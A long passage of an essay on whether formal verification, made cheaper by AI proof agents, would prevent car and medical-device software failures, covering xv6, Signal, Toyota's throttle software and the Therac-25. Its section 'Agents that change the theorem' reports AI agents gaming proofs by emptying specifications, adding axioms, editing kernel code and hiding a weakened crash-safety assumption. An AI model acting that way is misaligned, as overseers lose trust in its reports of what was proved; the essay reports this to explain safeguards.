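By this measure, verifying xv6 took about a thirtieth of the human labour per line that seL4 did. The fraction is about a seventeenth without the nine person-years that seL4's team spent on reusable tools and the half-year on specifications. At the labour cost in the 2014 seL4 paper, the 0.56 person-years spent on xv6 would cost about $78,000. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, which brings the total to about $12 a line, excluding rented computers. seL4 cost $362 a line, though that figure includes writing the kernel.

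The comparison is rough. The 102 days are elapsed time, and nobody recorded how many hours the researchers worked. The theorems also differ: seL4's main proof shows that the kernel does what a full abstract specification says, while the xv6 theorem describes the console output for certain commands. But the xv6 proof covers start-up code and simultaneous work on several cores, which seL4's team left out. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could use logical tools and a processor model that did not exist when the seL4 project began, so AI does not account for all of the time saved. xv6 is also a teaching kernel, and a commercial kernel would have more features and more awkward code.

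Lean's developers (2026) give a more cautious figure from a smaller project. They report that Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify the part of the Move programming language that checks whether programs use references to data safely. He took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI, which implies that AI made the work four or five times faster. Nobody did the same proof without AI to test that estimate. Claude handled routine cases and repairs, while the new ideas still came from people. One of those ideas, how to reason about function calls, took two days.

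Experts led both projects, so a pump maker without an expert could not expect the same savings. With one, proving a 1,000-line dose-control program correct might take one person about a month at the xv6 rate, instead of more than a year at the seL4 rate.

According to the table, the xv6 proof has about 190 lines for each line of code, nearly nine times seL4's ratio. This is partly because it deals with individual machine instructions. Agents also spelled out steps that a person would leave to a search procedure, because those are quicker to check when written out. An agent later translated the whole proof into Lean at about half the length, which supports Heiser's view that the number of lines in a proof is a poor measure of what a team has achieved.

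### Repairing proofs after an update

The researchers updated the proof 26 times to match new versions of xv6. Even a small change to the source code moves machine instructions to new addresses, which breaks the proofs that mention the old ones. The median repair took 35 minutes of an agent's time and two instructions from a person, and the longest took 12.2 hours. The repairs they could measure took 39.5 hours in total, less than 2% of the agents' working time.

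In seL4, repairing the proof after even a small local optimisation took a person two to three days. If proofs for commercial products can be repaired cheaply, that weakens one of the main objections to requiring proof, which is that it would discourage makers from improving their software. But the xv6 changes were mostly small, and none was comparable to adding reply capabilities to seL4, which took a year.

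Changing what the software must do took longer. When the researchers needed a stronger guarantee from one of the kernel's functions, agents had to revise many other files that relied on it. They often found problems one at a time, and each round took about an hour. A pump maker could therefore expect to repair the proof quickly after speeding up the dose check, but more slowly after adding a separate limit for children.

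### Turning tests into proofs

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, applied AI to far more software but proved much less about each program. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes their proofs about 123 open-source libraries that Google already tests by fuzzing. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

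Claude converted these fuzz tests, small programs that call part of a library with many inputs and watch for crashes, into theorems. It proved that each program would exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where tests enter the libraries. They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V and running on a model of the processor and of Linux. They do not cover code that the tests never reach.

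This approach avoids most of the work of writing specifications, because "does not crash" means much the same for every library. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that a program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. That is about 33 lines per instruction, compared with about 180 for xv6, whose total includes proofs about its user programs.

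Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow (a memory-safety error) in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. These libraries had already been through large-scale automatic testing, so this is good evidence for Dijkstra's point about the limits of testing.

But the infusion pump's original dose check would pass this kind of proof, unless a programmer had added an assertion that no accepted order exceeds 5,000 units. A law that required proof that software won't crash could therefore be cheap to comply with and still allow this pump to be sold.

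### Security guarantees for Signal

Google DeepMind proved deeper properties of a narrower piece of software, libsignal, which is the Signal messaging app's own implementation of its protocol. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use the protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs that connect the protocol's security to libsignal's compiled code. Earlier proofs about widely used protocols had not covered the unmodified code.

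The proofs cover the exchange where two users agree on their first secret key, and the procedure that keeps changing the key as they talk. An attacker who steals the current key should not be able to read earlier messages, and the conversation should become secure again after the theft. DeepMind proved such properties in two ways. Symbolic proofs assume that nobody can decrypt a message without the key, and show that an attacker cannot obtain the key by intercepting and combining messages. Computational proofs allow the attacker to try to break the encryption, and show that success would require solving a problem that cryptographers assume is too hard to solve.

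The project took four weeks. Experts worked with several AI models to turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and people reviewed every specification. Agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. To check that the specifications could detect real faults, the team put two old bugs back into test versions of the program, and machine-checked proofs showed that each bug violated a security theorem. The team found no new vulnerabilities in the code it examined.

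EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs cover a small test program linked to libsignal, not the whole library. They assume that Signal generates its keys properly. The computational proofs cover only attackers without quantum computers, though a symbolic proof covers a future quantum attack on the first exchange. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* adds that the project did not cover group chats, the phone apps or side-channel attacks, which exploit clues such as timing.

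A reader of the blog post *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) asked who would read six million lines of proof. De Millo and colleagues asked much the same question in 1979. Lean, the proof checker, verifies the proof, but DeepMind's agents also chose the 1% or so of the work that people should look at again. This saved a lot of time, but it's a weaker safeguard than Lean because an agent that misunderstands an assumption may also fail to flag it.

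### Agents that change the theorem

An agent that cannot prove a theorem may prove an easier one instead. One agent working on xv6 could not verify a function because the function had a bug that the agent had not noticed. It changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. Early in the project, agents also made functions' specifications easier to prove, sometimes by emptying them.

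The researchers nearly missed a worse case. The agents had written a theorem that the file system survives a power failure, but it assumed that the computer restarted with a brand-new disk every time, so it did not cover the data on the disk when the power failed. The agents had recorded this in a design document, in a long list that the researchers had not read in full. The researchers learned of it only when they asked an agent to confirm that every part of the project was complete.

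The researchers limited such problems by keeping specifications and proofs in separate files and using a program to list every axiom the final theorem used. The final theorem also offered protection because it doesn't mention the kernel's internal specifications, so the final proof would fail if an agent weakened one of them too much.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes stricter controls. Its agents wrote proofs for two cryptographic libraries but could not change the code that runs or the human-written specifications. Automatic checks rejected any attempt to weaken a claim or add to the proof's assumptions. The project needed these checks because agents had produced "false successes". However, the checks stop only the kinds of cheating their designers anticipated.

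Kleppmann's claim that a model's nonsense does not matter therefore applies only to the proof, not to the theorem being proved. A regulator who accepted AI-written proofs would need a specification that the agents could not edit and a list of every assumption.

### Specifications, hardware models and computing

The xv6 theorem depends on 4,627 lines of the researchers' own definitions, 1,591 of which describe what the console may show, and on about 21,000 lines that describe the RISC-V processor. The Signal proofs depend on a similar total, about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. These totals are tiny compared with the millions of lines that the agents wrote, but reading that much properly would still be a large job for a regulator.

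Many products use the same chips, so manufacturers could share a processor model, but they would have to pay for models of their own sensors, motors and other devices. Such models also need testing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small programs on an emulator, a simulated chip or a physical board, and found 35 discrepancies between the results and their model. For example, their model disk always completed requests in the order it received them, but the emulator's disk sometimes did not. After correcting the model, they had to revise the disk driver's proof.

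They also found a bug in the processor model, which the RISC-V standards body maintains. Adopting the correction took almost 11 hours of agent time, partly because it came with other updates. The physical board lacked some registers that xv6 uses, so a correct proof about the model does not mean that the kernel would run on that board.

The researchers paid little for computing, but their flat subscription price may understate its cost. The agents ran for 2,153 hours in total and processed 174 billion input tokens (pieces of text), mostly by rereading stored material. At only ten cents per million tokens, the input alone would cost about $17,000, still much less than the researchers' labour. Checking the finished proof takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine.

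Proofs of larger systems could cost far more. At $12 a line, a proof of a small embedded Linux kernel with 300,000 lines would cost about $3.6 million, compared with $110 million at seL4's rate. If the work grows with the square of the program's size, the proof would cost about $160 million. The agents did poorly on xv6 whenever they lacked good abstractions, which is a reason to doubt the $3.6 million estimate.

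Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that proofs would soon become vastly cheaper and that formal verification would become mainstream. Proofs did become vastly cheaper within a year, at least for projects led by experts. There is less evidence that verification is becoming mainstream, since AI companies and university researchers did most of this work, and neither xv6 nor Signal controls a car or a medical device. Kleppmann also expected the main difficulty to move to writing the specification, which he considered far quicker than writing a proof by hand. It probably still is, but the xv6 researchers spent much of their own effort on specifications and abstractions, where AI saved much less work than it did on proofs.

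## Whether proof would prevent car software failures

As with the infusion pump, a proof of a car's code would not prevent failures caused by a gap in the specification or a broken part. When two parts work correctly on their own but fail together, a proof would help only if someone had specified how they must interact. The number of crashes that proof would prevent therefore depends on how often code errors cause them. That is hard to establish, even for the sudden accelerations in Toyota cars, which investigators have studied more closely than almost any other car software failure.

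### Sudden acceleration in Toyotas

In older cars a mechanical linkage connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the linkage with sensors, a computer and a motor, so a software fault could in principle open the throttle when nobody was pressing the pedal. US regulators received 3,054 complaints of unintended acceleration in Toyotas between 2000 and 2010. Investigations intensified after a 2009 crash in San Diego killed four people, though investigators blamed that crash on a floor mat that trapped the pedal.

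The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA to examine the electronics. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) focuses on the 2005 Camry. NASA's software engineers had access to the source code for four months, on Toyota's premises.

The engineers first ran several static analysers. One flagged 962 possible buffer overruns, and another found a real mistake, where the program wrote 17 bytes into a 16-byte array. The engineers confirmed that the extra byte did no harm, and they found nothing behind the other warnings that could make a car accelerate.

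NASA also model-checked six parts of the software. Three met their specifications, one check was inconclusive, and two parts had possible faults that depended on unrealistic delays. The engineers would have preferred to check the whole throttle system against a single property, for example that the throttle never opens fully unless the driver has pressed the pedal to the floor (a real specification would also have to allow for cruise control). That check required a model of everything that feeds data to the software, which Toyota didn't have and NASA had no time to build.

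NASA found no software defect that would cause unintended acceleration by itself, but warned that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood left out that warning when he said, "There is no electronic-based cause", according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*.

NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) attributes unintended acceleration to floor mats, sticking pedals and drivers who pressed the wrong pedal. Toyota had already recalled more than seven million vehicles because of the mats and sticking pedals. NHTSA also inspected cars from incidents in 2010. Their data recorders indicated that drivers had pressed the accelerator and braked late or not at all, except in one case of a trapped pedal.

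### Bookout v. Toyota

In September 2007 a 2005 Toyota Camry crashed in Oklahoma, injuring the driver and killing her passenger. Neither the floor mat recall nor the pedal recall covered that model year. Toyota argued that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal, but in October 2013 a jury blamed the throttle software and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014) reports that this was the only case about the throttle software that had gone to trial.

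In his slides for the jury, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Michael Barr explained how the software could have failed. He testified for the plaintiffs, as did Koopman, and his team had studied Toyota's code for about 18 months. The engine computer ran 24 tasks, programs that take turns on one processor. The operating system kept one bit for each task, and if that bit flipped, the task stopped. "Task X" read the accelerator pedal and calculated how far to open the throttle, and another task then moved the throttle motor. If Task X stopped, the throttle could stay open whatever the driver did with the accelerator.

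The computer's five fail-safe modes were also part of Task X, so they would stop with it. For most tasks, a watchdog timer, which restarts a computer when its software stops reporting, could not detect that the task had stopped. In one test with the cruise control set to 68 miles an hour, the car passed 90 after Task X stopped, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

Barr also found that NASA had worked from wrong information. Toyota had told NASA that the stack, the memory for temporary data, was never more than 41% full. Barr calculated that it could be 94% full, even before counting functions that call themselves. NASA had also wrongly believed that the main memory corrected flipped bits. NASA never received the code for a second chip that monitored the main processor, and Toyota itself had no copy.

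However, nobody showed that a bit had flipped in the car that crashed. Barr conceded that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, because restarting the car erases the evidence. He inferred that Task X had probably stopped running, since inspectors had found no mechanical fault, photographs showed no trapped pedal, and the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle was closed.

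An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) calls this theory "not credible". If Task X died and the driver then pressed or released the brake, the monitor chip should have forced the throttle to idle within about a fifth of a second. The theory is most plausible if her foot was already on the brake when Task X died. But then she was probably not pressing the accelerator, so the throttle would have stuck near idle and the brakes would have stopped the car.

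One possible answer, from Barr's slides, is that a single memory error could both kill the task and overwrite the throttle setting. That could happen, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The article's author had not seen the source code and later worked for carmakers. On balance, the evidence shows that the software had dangerous weaknesses, but not that they caused this crash. A civil jury had to decide only what was more likely than not. Toyota paid a $1.2 billion penalty in 2014 to settle a criminal case, but that penalty concerned only its concealment of the floor mat and pedal problems.

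### Which of the alleged defects proof would exclude

| Alleged problem | What would have excluded it |
| --- | --- |
| Buffer overflows and invalid pointers | A proof of memory safety, or a static analyser built to miss none |
| Stack overflow | Automatic stack analysis, once the team had removed functions that call themselves |
| Two tasks changing the same data at once | Model checking or proof, though the amount of shared data makes this hard |
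| A bit that radiation flips in memory | Error-correcting memory or duplicate copies; ordinary proofs assume that memory works |
| A watchdog that misses dead tasks | Proof, but only if the specification requires the watchdog to monitor every task |
| A floor mat that traps the pedal | No proof about the existing software |

The stack is the clearest case for rigorous methods. Toyota's tool calculated a maximum of 1,688 bytes out of 4,096, the source of the 41% figure, but according to its manual, the tool could not handle functions that call themselves. Toyota relied on manual review, spare memory and the fact that no test had ended in a restart. A rule requiring proof that the stack cannot overflow would have forced Toyota to rewrite those functions.

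Flipped bits are harder to exclude. Koopman estimates that the 430,000 or so Camrys from one model year would have about 31 dangerous hardware faults a year if each car were driven an hour a day. The estimate is rough, and fail-safes would catch some of the faults. Engineers can prove that software tolerates any single flipped bit, but only if their model includes such faults.

Proving Toyota's existing code correct would also have been difficult. NASA counted 11,528 variables that any task could change, so a proof about one task would have to show that no other task interferes with it.

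The most useful change would have been a new requirement that the brake override the accelerator. A proof that the software met its original specification would not have added this feature. NASA noted that brake override protects against unwanted engine power whether the cause is electronic, mechanical or in the software. Barr thought the monitor chip could have restarted the main computer whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing, at no extra cost per car. After NASA's study, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced plans to propose a rule requiring brake override.

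### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

Manufacturers recalled more than 29 million vehicles in the United States in 2025, according to NHTSA (2026). Estimates of how many of these recalls involved software vary. AutoSoftToday's *Software Recall Statistics* counts 232 software recalls covering nearly 18 million vehicles, while the trade publication Digital Dealer counts 119 covering 8.2 million. The two sources probably define software recalls differently, since AutoSoftToday's list includes mechanical failures such as a worn transmission valve.

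The table sorts four recalls, using figures from AutoSoftToday and Envorso's *Software Recall Statistics*. The third column is partly a judgement, because recall notices usually describe the symptom first.

| Recall | Vehicles | Likely fault | Would proof have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ford, May 2025: rear-view camera image may not appear | 1,076,138 | Code error | Probably |
| Polestar 2, September 2025: rear-view camera, third repair | 27,816 | Integration fault | Only if it covered the camera, the computers and the link between them |
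| Ford, July 2025: fuel injector may crack and cause a fire | 694,271 | Broken part | No |
| General Motors, February 2026: valve failure may lock rear wheels | 43,732 | Broken part, and perhaps a missing requirement to detect it | Only if the specification required detection |

A software recall can therefore involve correct code, so counting every such recall as a failure that proof would prevent exaggerates the case for proof. Many recalls also concern screens and cameras, whose failure matters to a driver reversing near a child but is less dangerous than a loss of braking.

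The recalls provide better evidence about repairs. Makers had to redo 13.4% of the software recalls counted in AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*. For example, Volvo recalled 413,151 vehicles in May because of their rear-view cameras. It had repaired nearly 93% of them by December, but then had to start again with different software. Trying to prove that the first repair would always display the image might have exposed the fault before release, provided the fault was in the code.

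### Many computers and many suppliers

The 2005 Camry's engine controller had about 257,000 lines of C, not counting comments and header files, about 30 times as many as seL4. Barr says some carmakers boast of more than 100 processors in a car. *This Car Runs on Code* (Charette, 2009) estimates that a premium car has close to 100 million lines of software. Much of this is in navigation and entertainment systems, while a window or mirror controller may need only a small program.

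A carmaker that wanted to prove only the critical controllers' software correct would first have to separate those controllers from the rest. *An AUTOSAR-Aligned Architectural Study of Vulnerabilities in Automotive SoC Software* (2025) examines 180 security flaws in the software of car chips. Flaws in the graphics code had the widest variety of causes. Many different mistakes led to buffer overflows or to the use of memory after it had been freed, and memory safety would rule out both. These findings do not show that the flaws caused crashes.

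The carmaker may also lack the code. Toyota specified the Camry's engine software, while its supplier Denso did the detailed design and wrote the code. If a law had required Toyota to prove the whole throttle system correct, Denso would have had to hand over the monitor chip's code or prove that code correct itself.

Carmakers now update software frequently, often remotely. AutoSoftToday's *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup* (2026) counts 39 software recalls in the first three months of the year, covering about 7 million vehicles. Makers could repair 82% of those vehicles remotely. If the software had been proved correct, they would also have to revise the proof for each new version.

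Researchers have verified some parts of car software, though usually as models or prototypes. Choi (2014) model-checked Trampoline, an open-source car operating system, and reported possible safety faults. Marinescu and colleagues (2014) analysed a model of Volvo's prototype brake-by-wire system, in which electronics connect the pedal to the brakes. Duggirala and colleagues (2015) verified a simplified engine controller that Toyota researchers had published as a challenge problem. Among carmakers, NIO has gone furthest by building its SkyOS operating system on seL4, as Heiser reports in *seL4*.

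### A proof about following distance

Proofs can also cover how a car moves. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, proved that cars using a certain control rule never run into the car ahead. Their model combines the laws of motion with a controller that makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. The leading car travels at speed *v*ₗ and can brake no harder than *B*. The following car travels at speed *v*, can accelerate at up to *A*, and can always brake at *b* or more, where *b* is no greater than *B*. The follower may choose its own acceleration until the next decision only if

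gap > *v*²/2*b* − *v*ₗ²/2*B* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v*).

Otherwise it must brake. The first term is the follower's stopping distance and the second is the leader's. The last term covers the worst case, in which the follower accelerates as hard as possible for the ε seconds before its next decision and then brakes from the higher speed.

The proof relies on the invariant that the follower would stop short of where the leader would stop. Braking preserves this because the follower's stopping point does not move forward and the leader's does not move back. The last term ensures that a free choice preserves it too. If the cars touched, the follower's stopping distance would have to be shorter than the leader's. Because the follower's guaranteed braking is no stronger, it would have to be moving more slowly, and a slower car can't run into a faster one from behind. The researchers extended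 the result to any number of cars and to lane changes.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), with *b* = 6, *B* = 8 and *A* = 2 metres per second squared, and ε half a second. The gap must be more than 39.1 metres. If worn brakes give the follower only 4 instead of 6, it needs 79 metres. With worn brakes and a gap of only 39.1 metres, the follower hits the leader at about 18 metres per second if the leader brakes as hard as it can while the follower is accelerating. If decisions come a second apart, the follower needs 60 metres even with good brakes.

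None of these crashes contradicts the theorem, because in each one the car no longer satisfies the theorem's assumptions. A designer could assume very weak brakes, but with *b* = 3 the gap would be 119 metres and other drivers would keep cutting in. The proof also covers only equations, not the code in any car. A carmaker would also need to prove that its program computes the rule correctly, including that squaring the speed does not overflow.

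The rule also takes the leader's position and speed as given. If the car's sensors and software miss the leader, the controller treats the road as empty and does not brake for the leader.

### Nobody can specify a pedestrian

Modern cars detect other road users largely with neural networks, which are programs that learn from labelled examples. To prove such a network correct, someone would have to define which camera images contain a pedestrian. The definition would have to include a child half hidden behind a parked van and a person pushing a bicycle, and exclude a pedestrian pictured on a poster. People can recognise these cases but cannot write a rule for them in terms of pixels, which is why engineers use programs that learn.

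It is possible to analyse neural networks. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved properties of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid each other. Those networks take five numbers as input, such as distance and speed, so people can state what the advice should be in certain situations.

For images, researchers can prove a weaker property called robustness: small changes to a given picture do not change the label the network gives it. This rules out some errors, but it does not show that the original label was right. For example, a network that labelled every picture "empty road" would be robust. Verified monitors have the same problem if they rely on the network to locate obstacles.

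A closed road is also hard to specify, as Waymo's driverless cars show. Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November after several entered a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. "Never enter a closed road" is easy to write in English, but a road may be closed by cones, a sign, a parked patrol car or an officer's gesture, and a specification would have to define which arrangements of these count as a closure.

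Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted, so its cars could have kept a proved safe distance from every other vehicle and still driven into the closure. Proof can help with the software that carries out a decision to brake or stop, but makers have to rely mainly on testing and road experience for the decision itself. That experience can be good evidence. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A law that required proof of everything the software does would keep such cars off the road, even if they are safer than the drivers they replace.

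## Whether proof would prevent medical device failures

Proof should suit many medical devices better than it suits cars, because these devices only have to deliver what a clinician ordered, while a car has to recognise pedestrians, a task nobody can specify. One test of this is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that advocates of proof cite. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) installed eleven of the machines, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

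### Two programming errors in the Therac-25

Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, regulators' files and AECL's descriptions of its software. The machine could treat shallow tumours with electrons. For deeper ones, it used about 100 times as much current and put a target in the beam to convert the electrons to X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place, either magnets to spread the electrons or the target and a filter for the X-rays. A third position held a mirror that staff used for aiming while the beam was off. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could burn through the patient.

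In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds, while the software was setting the machine's bending magnets for X-rays. The software should have detected any edit during that time, but a programming error made it stop checking after the first of several short delays. Another part of the program read the correction and turned the turntable to the electron position. The machine then fired with X-ray settings through the electron equipment.

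The patient's prescription was 180 rads, and later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000. The console displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose lower than prescribed, so the operator pressed the key to proceed and the machine fired again. He died five months later. The same error gave a second patient at the hospital a fatal overdose three weeks after the first. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist told them to enter the data faster.

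The accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. The software used a one-byte variable to decide whether to check the turntable's position, and zero meant no check was needed. While the machine waited for the operator, it ran a set-up routine several hundred times and added one to the variable on each pass. A byte can hold only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" at one of those moments, with the mirror still in the beam. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He already had terminal cancer, and he died in April of complications related to the overdose.

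If operators press "set" at random moments, this fault appears about once in 256 tries. Testers would need about 770 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

### The missing interlocks

AECL's earlier machine, the Therac-20, had the same editing fault as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew up to three times a week when new students started using it, because they made and corrected so many typing errors. Nobody was hurt, because separate protective circuits kept the beam off. AECL decided not to duplicate all of the Therac-20's protective circuits and mechanical interlocks in the Therac-25, and relied on software checks instead.

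| Cause | Would proof have caught it? | Specification needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Editing error | Yes, if the proof covered tasks that run at the same time | The beam comes on only if its settings and the turntable both match the prescription on the screen |
| One-byte counter | Yes | No arithmetic overflows, or the beam comes on only with the turntable in a treatment position |
| Missing interlocks | No | A requirement for the whole machine that no single fault can cause an overdose |

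A proof that the program never crashes would have missed the editing error, because the program didn't crash. Proofs about each task alone could also have missed it, since it came from two tasks that shared memory without proper coordination. The counter error was easier to catch. As with the infusion pump's multiplication, an attempt to prove that the arithmetic can't overflow would have exposed it, even if the specification didn't mention radiation.

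AECL, which made the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, had little in the way of written specifications to prove its software against. One person had written the software in assembly language, and a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, complained of an apparent lack of documentation on its specifications. A legal requirement for proof would at least have forced AECL to write down when the beam was allowed to come on. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

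However, the interlocks would have protected patients from more than coding errors. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch that reported the turntable's position. Leveson and Turner thought a software error was more likely. But if the switch had been at fault, even a program proved correct would have acted on its false signal and turned on the beam. AECL eventually added a separate sensor for the turntable and a circuit that stops the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software does.

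A proof about the Therac-25's beam would have prevented at least three of the machine's six overdoses: the two in Tyler and the one in Yakima in 1987. It would probably have prevented the Hamilton overdose too. Nobody established what caused the other two.

The Therac-25 is a poor guide to other accidents, though. Leveson and Turner considered it unusual because coding errors played a part, whereas most computer-related accidents they knew of came from missing or mistaken requirements. Leveson (2017) argues in *The Therac-25* that engineers spend too much effort showing that software meets its requirements and too little finding out what the requirements should be. She bases this on thirty years of investigating accidents and reading accident reports, but gives no count.

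### What recalled devices had wrong with them

In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn studied 383 software-related recalls in the FDA's records from 1983 to 1997 and could identify the type of fault in 342. The last column below is a judgement about what proof could do and does not come from their paper.

| Type of fault | Share of the 342 | Would proof help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
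| Logic, such as mishandling two events that occur together | 43% | Often, if the specification covers the situation |
| Calculation, such as an overflow or a wrong constant | 24% | Usually, unless the formula itself is wrong |
| Side effects of a change | 6% | Yes, if the maker repairs the proof after each change |
| Invalid or inconsistent data | 5% | Sometimes |
| Requirements | 4% | No, though writing the specification might reveal the mistake |
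| Others, including timing and missing functions | 18% | Sometimes |

The 4% for requirements is probably too low. Wallace and Kuhn had only short descriptions of each recall, and when they could not tell whether a logic error began in the requirements, the design or the code, they usually counted it as logic.

Their findings also support a cheaper remedy, which is to test every pair of settings. In 109 cases the description was detailed enough to show what would trigger the fault, and such testing would have found 98% of these faults. One ventilator, for example, could fail when its altitude was set to 0 metres and its flow to less than 2.2 litres a minute. A device with 20 settings of ten values each has 10²⁰ combinations, but 180 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of values. Only three of the 109 faults needed more than two conditions. The most complex needed four, including that 31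 days had passed and that the battery was charged.

This is good evidence that many makers could have avoided recalls without proving their software correct. It is weaker evidence about the most dangerous faults, because none of the 383 failures had killed or seriously injured anyone, and makers may describe mainly the simple faults in detail. Testing pairs of settings also does not vary how fast an operator types, so it could easily have missed the fault that killed the patients in Tyler.

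Later estimates of the share of recalls that involve software range from 6% to 24%. Wallace and Kuhn put it at 6% for 1983 to 1991. A study led by Daniel Kramer of Harvard attributed 15.1% of 1,845 recalls to software and 49.8% to mechanical problems, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures* (2013) gives 22.9%, or 1,210 recalls, but that includes faults in computer hardware and batteries. A chart in the FDA's 2011 report gave 24%, but an engineer quoted in FDAnews' *Expert Questions Recall Numbers, Advises Better Testing Procedures* (2012) objected that the report never explained the figure. *What's Behind Medtech's Recall Epidemic*, an article in the trade magazine MD+DI, puts the share since 2010 at nearly 8%.

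Ronquillo and Zuckerman examined devices recalled from 2011 through 2015 mainly because of software defects. The trade publication MedTech Intelligence puts the total for those years at 627 recalls and 1.4 million units. The most recent figure is from the industry website MedDeviceGuide. Its *Medical Device Recall Trends 2024-2026* attributes 8.2% of recalls to software and reports a 31% rise in a year. The website compiled these numbers partly from the FDA's database, but they are not an official count.

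More recalls do not necessarily mean worse devices. FDA (2014) found that the annual number of recalls of all kinds rose by 97% between 2003 and 2012, and attributed increased reporting to efforts by the agency and industry to improve quality.

### Infusion pumps

Infusion pumps have a worse record than most devices. FDA's *White Paper* (2010) describes 87 recalls and about 56,000 reports of adverse events from 2005 through 2009, including numerous injuries and deaths. The FDA saw a reasonable probability of serious harm or death in 14 of the recalls. It named software defects, confusing displays, and mechanical or electrical failures as common problems, but did not say how many reports involved each.

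Proof is well suited to preventing some infusion pump failures. One pump occasionally registered a single press of the zero key as two, which could turn an order for 50 units into one for 500. Some pumps failed to sound an alarm when they should have. Proof would do less about a screen that doesn't make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms, and nothing about a cracked case or a fire.

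The FDA offered to run static analysis on infusion pump makers' code before it reviewed their pumps. It also worked with universities on a generic infusion pump, a public design that makers can adapt. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *The Generic Infusion Pump (GIP)*, the project supplies a hazard analysis, safety requirements and a model of a pump that lets patients request extra doses of painkiller.

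Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011), in *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, turned that design into a working prototype. They rewrote the model, which had more than 50 states and 100 transitions, for a model checker that can handle time limits. They checked it against the safety requirements, generated C code from it automatically and ran the code on the hardware of a used pump. The 97 requirements fell into four groups:

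- 20 that they could state formally and verify, such as an alert if someone pauses the pump for too long.
- 23 that they could state formally but not verify, because the model lacked detail. For example, it did not calculate how much drug was left.
- 31 that they could not state formally but could check on the finished pump, such as a date and time on each log entry.
- 23 that were vague or concerned the pump's surroundings. One was that interruptions at low flow rates "should be minimal".

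The team verified about a fifth of the requirements, and a more detailed model might have raised that to 44%. Some requirements matter more than others, so these fractions do not measure how much safer the pump became.

Even the verified requirements sometimes changed when the team formalized them. Under one requirement, the pump's self-test had to finish within a set time. The model did not describe the tests, so the team instead verified that the pump raises an alarm if they take too long. A pump whose self-test always overran would satisfy that version as long as it raised the alarm. The team also had to write code by hand to connect the generated program to the buttons and motor, and they tested this code instead of proving it correct. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in this kind of code.

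### Proofs about the keypad

When a nurse enters ten times the right dose, a hospital may record it as human error even if the pump's software helped cause it. Masci, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Formal Verification of Medical Device User Interfaces Using PVS*, looked for such causes in the code of a real pump. They translated its C++ code by hand into the language of PVS, a proof assistant, and used PVS to map every state the keypad and display could reach. They then tried to prove that the interface follows good design principles, such as telling the user when it ignores a key. When a proof failed, they worked out which key presses would reproduce the problem in the pump's own software.

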